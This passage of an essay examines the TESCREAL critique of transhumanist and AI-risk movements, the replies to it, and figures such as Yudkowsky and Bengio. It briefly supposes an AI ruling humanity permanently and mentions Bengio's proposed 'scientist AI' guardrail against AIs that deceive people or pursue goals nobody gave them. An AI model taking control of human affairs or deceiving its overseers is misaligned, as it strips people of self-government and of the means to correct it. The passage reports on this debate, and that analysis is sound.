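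A third possibility is that people survive but no longer run anything. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying, and he believed nobody could now stop superintelligence. Teslo objects that even the optimists leave little room for people to govern themselves. Her objection applies both to accelerationists who expect AI to take over gradually and to the young Yudkowsky, whose Friendly AI was meant to watch over the whole world. In *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, Faggella interviewed Yudkowsky for a podcast that asks what a "worthy successor" to humanity would be. Yudkowsky prefers making people smarter first, which is, among other things, a way to put off answering that question.

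### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and Torres began using the word TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a modern revival of a Russian tradition about immortality and space, and Rationalism is the community that formed around LessWrong. In a later encyclopaedia article, *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and says its central hope is a species of "posthumans" who spread through the universe, with AGI as the means. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Torres says of effective altruists and effective accelerationists that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical."

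Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their evidence under four headings.

- The movements share roots and members. Twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, and people such as Musk and Altman fit several of the labels at once.
- They promise both paradise and apocalypse, as many religions do, and the same people often predict both.
- Gebru and Torres find the prejudices of the old eugenicists in the new movements. They quote leading figures, cite support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence, and point to a preoccupation with IQ.
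- The movements have money. Billionaires including Thiel, Tallinn, Buterin and Andreessen have together given them tens of billions of dollars.

The history of the Extropians supports most of the first point, at least for the older movements. Some evidence supports the third as well. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) recalls finding an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student. It contained a racist claim about intelligence and a slur. Bostrom apologised in January 2023. One man's email can't establish what people in seven movements believe, but it shows that people on the list could discuss such claims as if they were merely being frank.

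The money is less convincing evidence of a single movement, since Thiel and Andreessen now oppose Yudkowsky. Adding up the spending on both sides of a dispute does not measure the strength of one movement. Torres also notes that Andreessen's Twitter profile once included the word "TESCREAList", but this could easily have been a joke, since accelerationists enjoy provoking their critics.

The link to eugenics is strongest in the most ambitious part of Yudkowsky's plan, human enhancement. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind their concern for safety. They have hardly hidden it, since they ask on their book's website for scientists and investors to help with enhancement. Their proposal doesn't call for coercion, whereas the worst part of the old eugenics was governments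 sterilising people they considered unfit. But selecting embryos for intelligence revives the idea of improving humanity by breeding, along with the old questions about who chooses the traits and who can afford them. A reader who dislikes this has a good reason to reject the enhancement plan, but that doesn't show superintelligence is safe.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument against AGI that doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers normally test a system against its purpose, but a machine meant to do everything has no definite purpose. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Their argument is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can check what a black box will do, although he worries about extinction and they worry mainly about harm AI is already doing.

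### The replies

Ozy Brennan's reply appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, so it is partly a defence by an interested party. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions that outsiders would find strange, and thinks the acronym can help a confused newcomer notice them. A medieval peasant who met a Republican and a Democrat would similarly be struck by how much they agreed about voting and free speech, but would be wrong to conclude that they wanted the same government. According to Brennan, Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it, since many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

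This answers the claim that there is one ideology, but partly misses what Gebru and Torres wrote. They acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold all these views or even know about them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) likewise says the acronym names "distinct but overlapping communities". Their narrower claim, that these ideas drive the race to build AGI, fits the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that fear of an apocalypse has not stopped such people from building AGI, but makes them want to build it first. This account doesn't fit Yudkowsky's institute, which now wants nobody to build AGI, or effective accelerationists, who mostly don't believe in the apocalypse.

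James Hughes, who runs the IEET, and Eli Sennesh object from the left. They have called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory and the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments". They say the label joins philosophies with incompatible principles and makes it harder to develop a left-wing vision of the future. Bungacast later invited them to explain what is wrong with the acronym, and whether one can think about a transhumanist future while dealing with today's technology, in *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). Their own politics support their case, since two socialists and a libertarian like More can all want longer lives while disagreeing about nearly everything governments should do. But it is unfair to call the critique a conspiracy theory. Much of the overlap is publicly documented, and Gebru and Torres don't need a secret plot to explain why people who read the same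 books and attended the same conferences have similar ideas.

(Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has complained that he has never in his life met a cosmist. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, so there is at least one.)

The critics have a stronger case when they say that the quarrel between the two camps takes attention away from other questions. The DAIR page cites the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who thinks people should pay more attention to whom AI systems include and exclude. The quarrel could distract from such questions even if the camps had nothing else in common. But this is no reason to ignore the risk of extinction, because governments can regulate biased software and dangerous superintelligence at the same time.

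### What ancestry can prove

A shared ancestry helps show where an idea came from and which related ideas a person may hold. Someone who spent the 1990s on the Extropians' list is much more likely than a random person to favour life extension. But that background is weak evidence of what they want to do about AI, because Yudkowsky, Goertzel and More all came from the same list and disagree about it. Yudkowsky himself changed his mind between 1999 and 2025 about whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence.

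Torres would also belong to the bundle if descent alone decided membership, because they were a longtermist philosopher before deciding that the ideology was dangerous. In November 2026, they announced plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026). *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own talk of secular religion to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. If doubtful origins were enough to refute a view, they might refute both sides.

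A defender of the bundle can answer that the camps share an aim and differ only about how to reach it. This is largely true of Yudkowsky, who wants enhanced researchers to build an aligned superintelligence in the end, so his halt would be a very long delay before a future that More would recognise. But people can also agree on the next step for opposite reasons. Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Goertzel is on what governments should do next year. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, as Brennan notes, and has written in favour of slowing or halting technological innovation in general, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop one technology and speed up others. They say that anyone who dislikes human enhancement can still join them in shutting down the AI companies and leave that argument for later.

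### People who came from outside

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are the hardest people to fit into the bundle. Hinton and Bengio did much of the work behind modern neural networks, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. None of them made his name in the Extropians' circle, but all three signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

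Perhaps the movement reached them indirectly. Bostrom's book had made the subject more respectable, and people from the same network had paid for much of the early research. But such influence doesn't make someone a transhumanist. Globaia, which summarises the 2024 paper for general readers, notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. If a scientist can belong to the bundle without believing in its aims or knowing about it, it is unclear what would show that he did not belong.

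Bengio's recent work shows a concern for safety that doesn't depend on any of those aims. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), he presented a "scientist AI" that would make honest predictions without preferring one outcome to another, somewhat as a scientific law does. In terms of the orthogonality argument, it would have a model of the world but no ranking of outcomes to act on. He hopes that such a machine could act as a guardrail and stop other AIs from deceiving people or developing goals nobody gave them, though somebody might connect its predictions to a machine that does have goals. The proposal makes sense to anyone who believes that very capable AI may come soon and may not do what its makers want. Bengio would have just as much reason to worry if he thought immortality and cities in space were nonsense.
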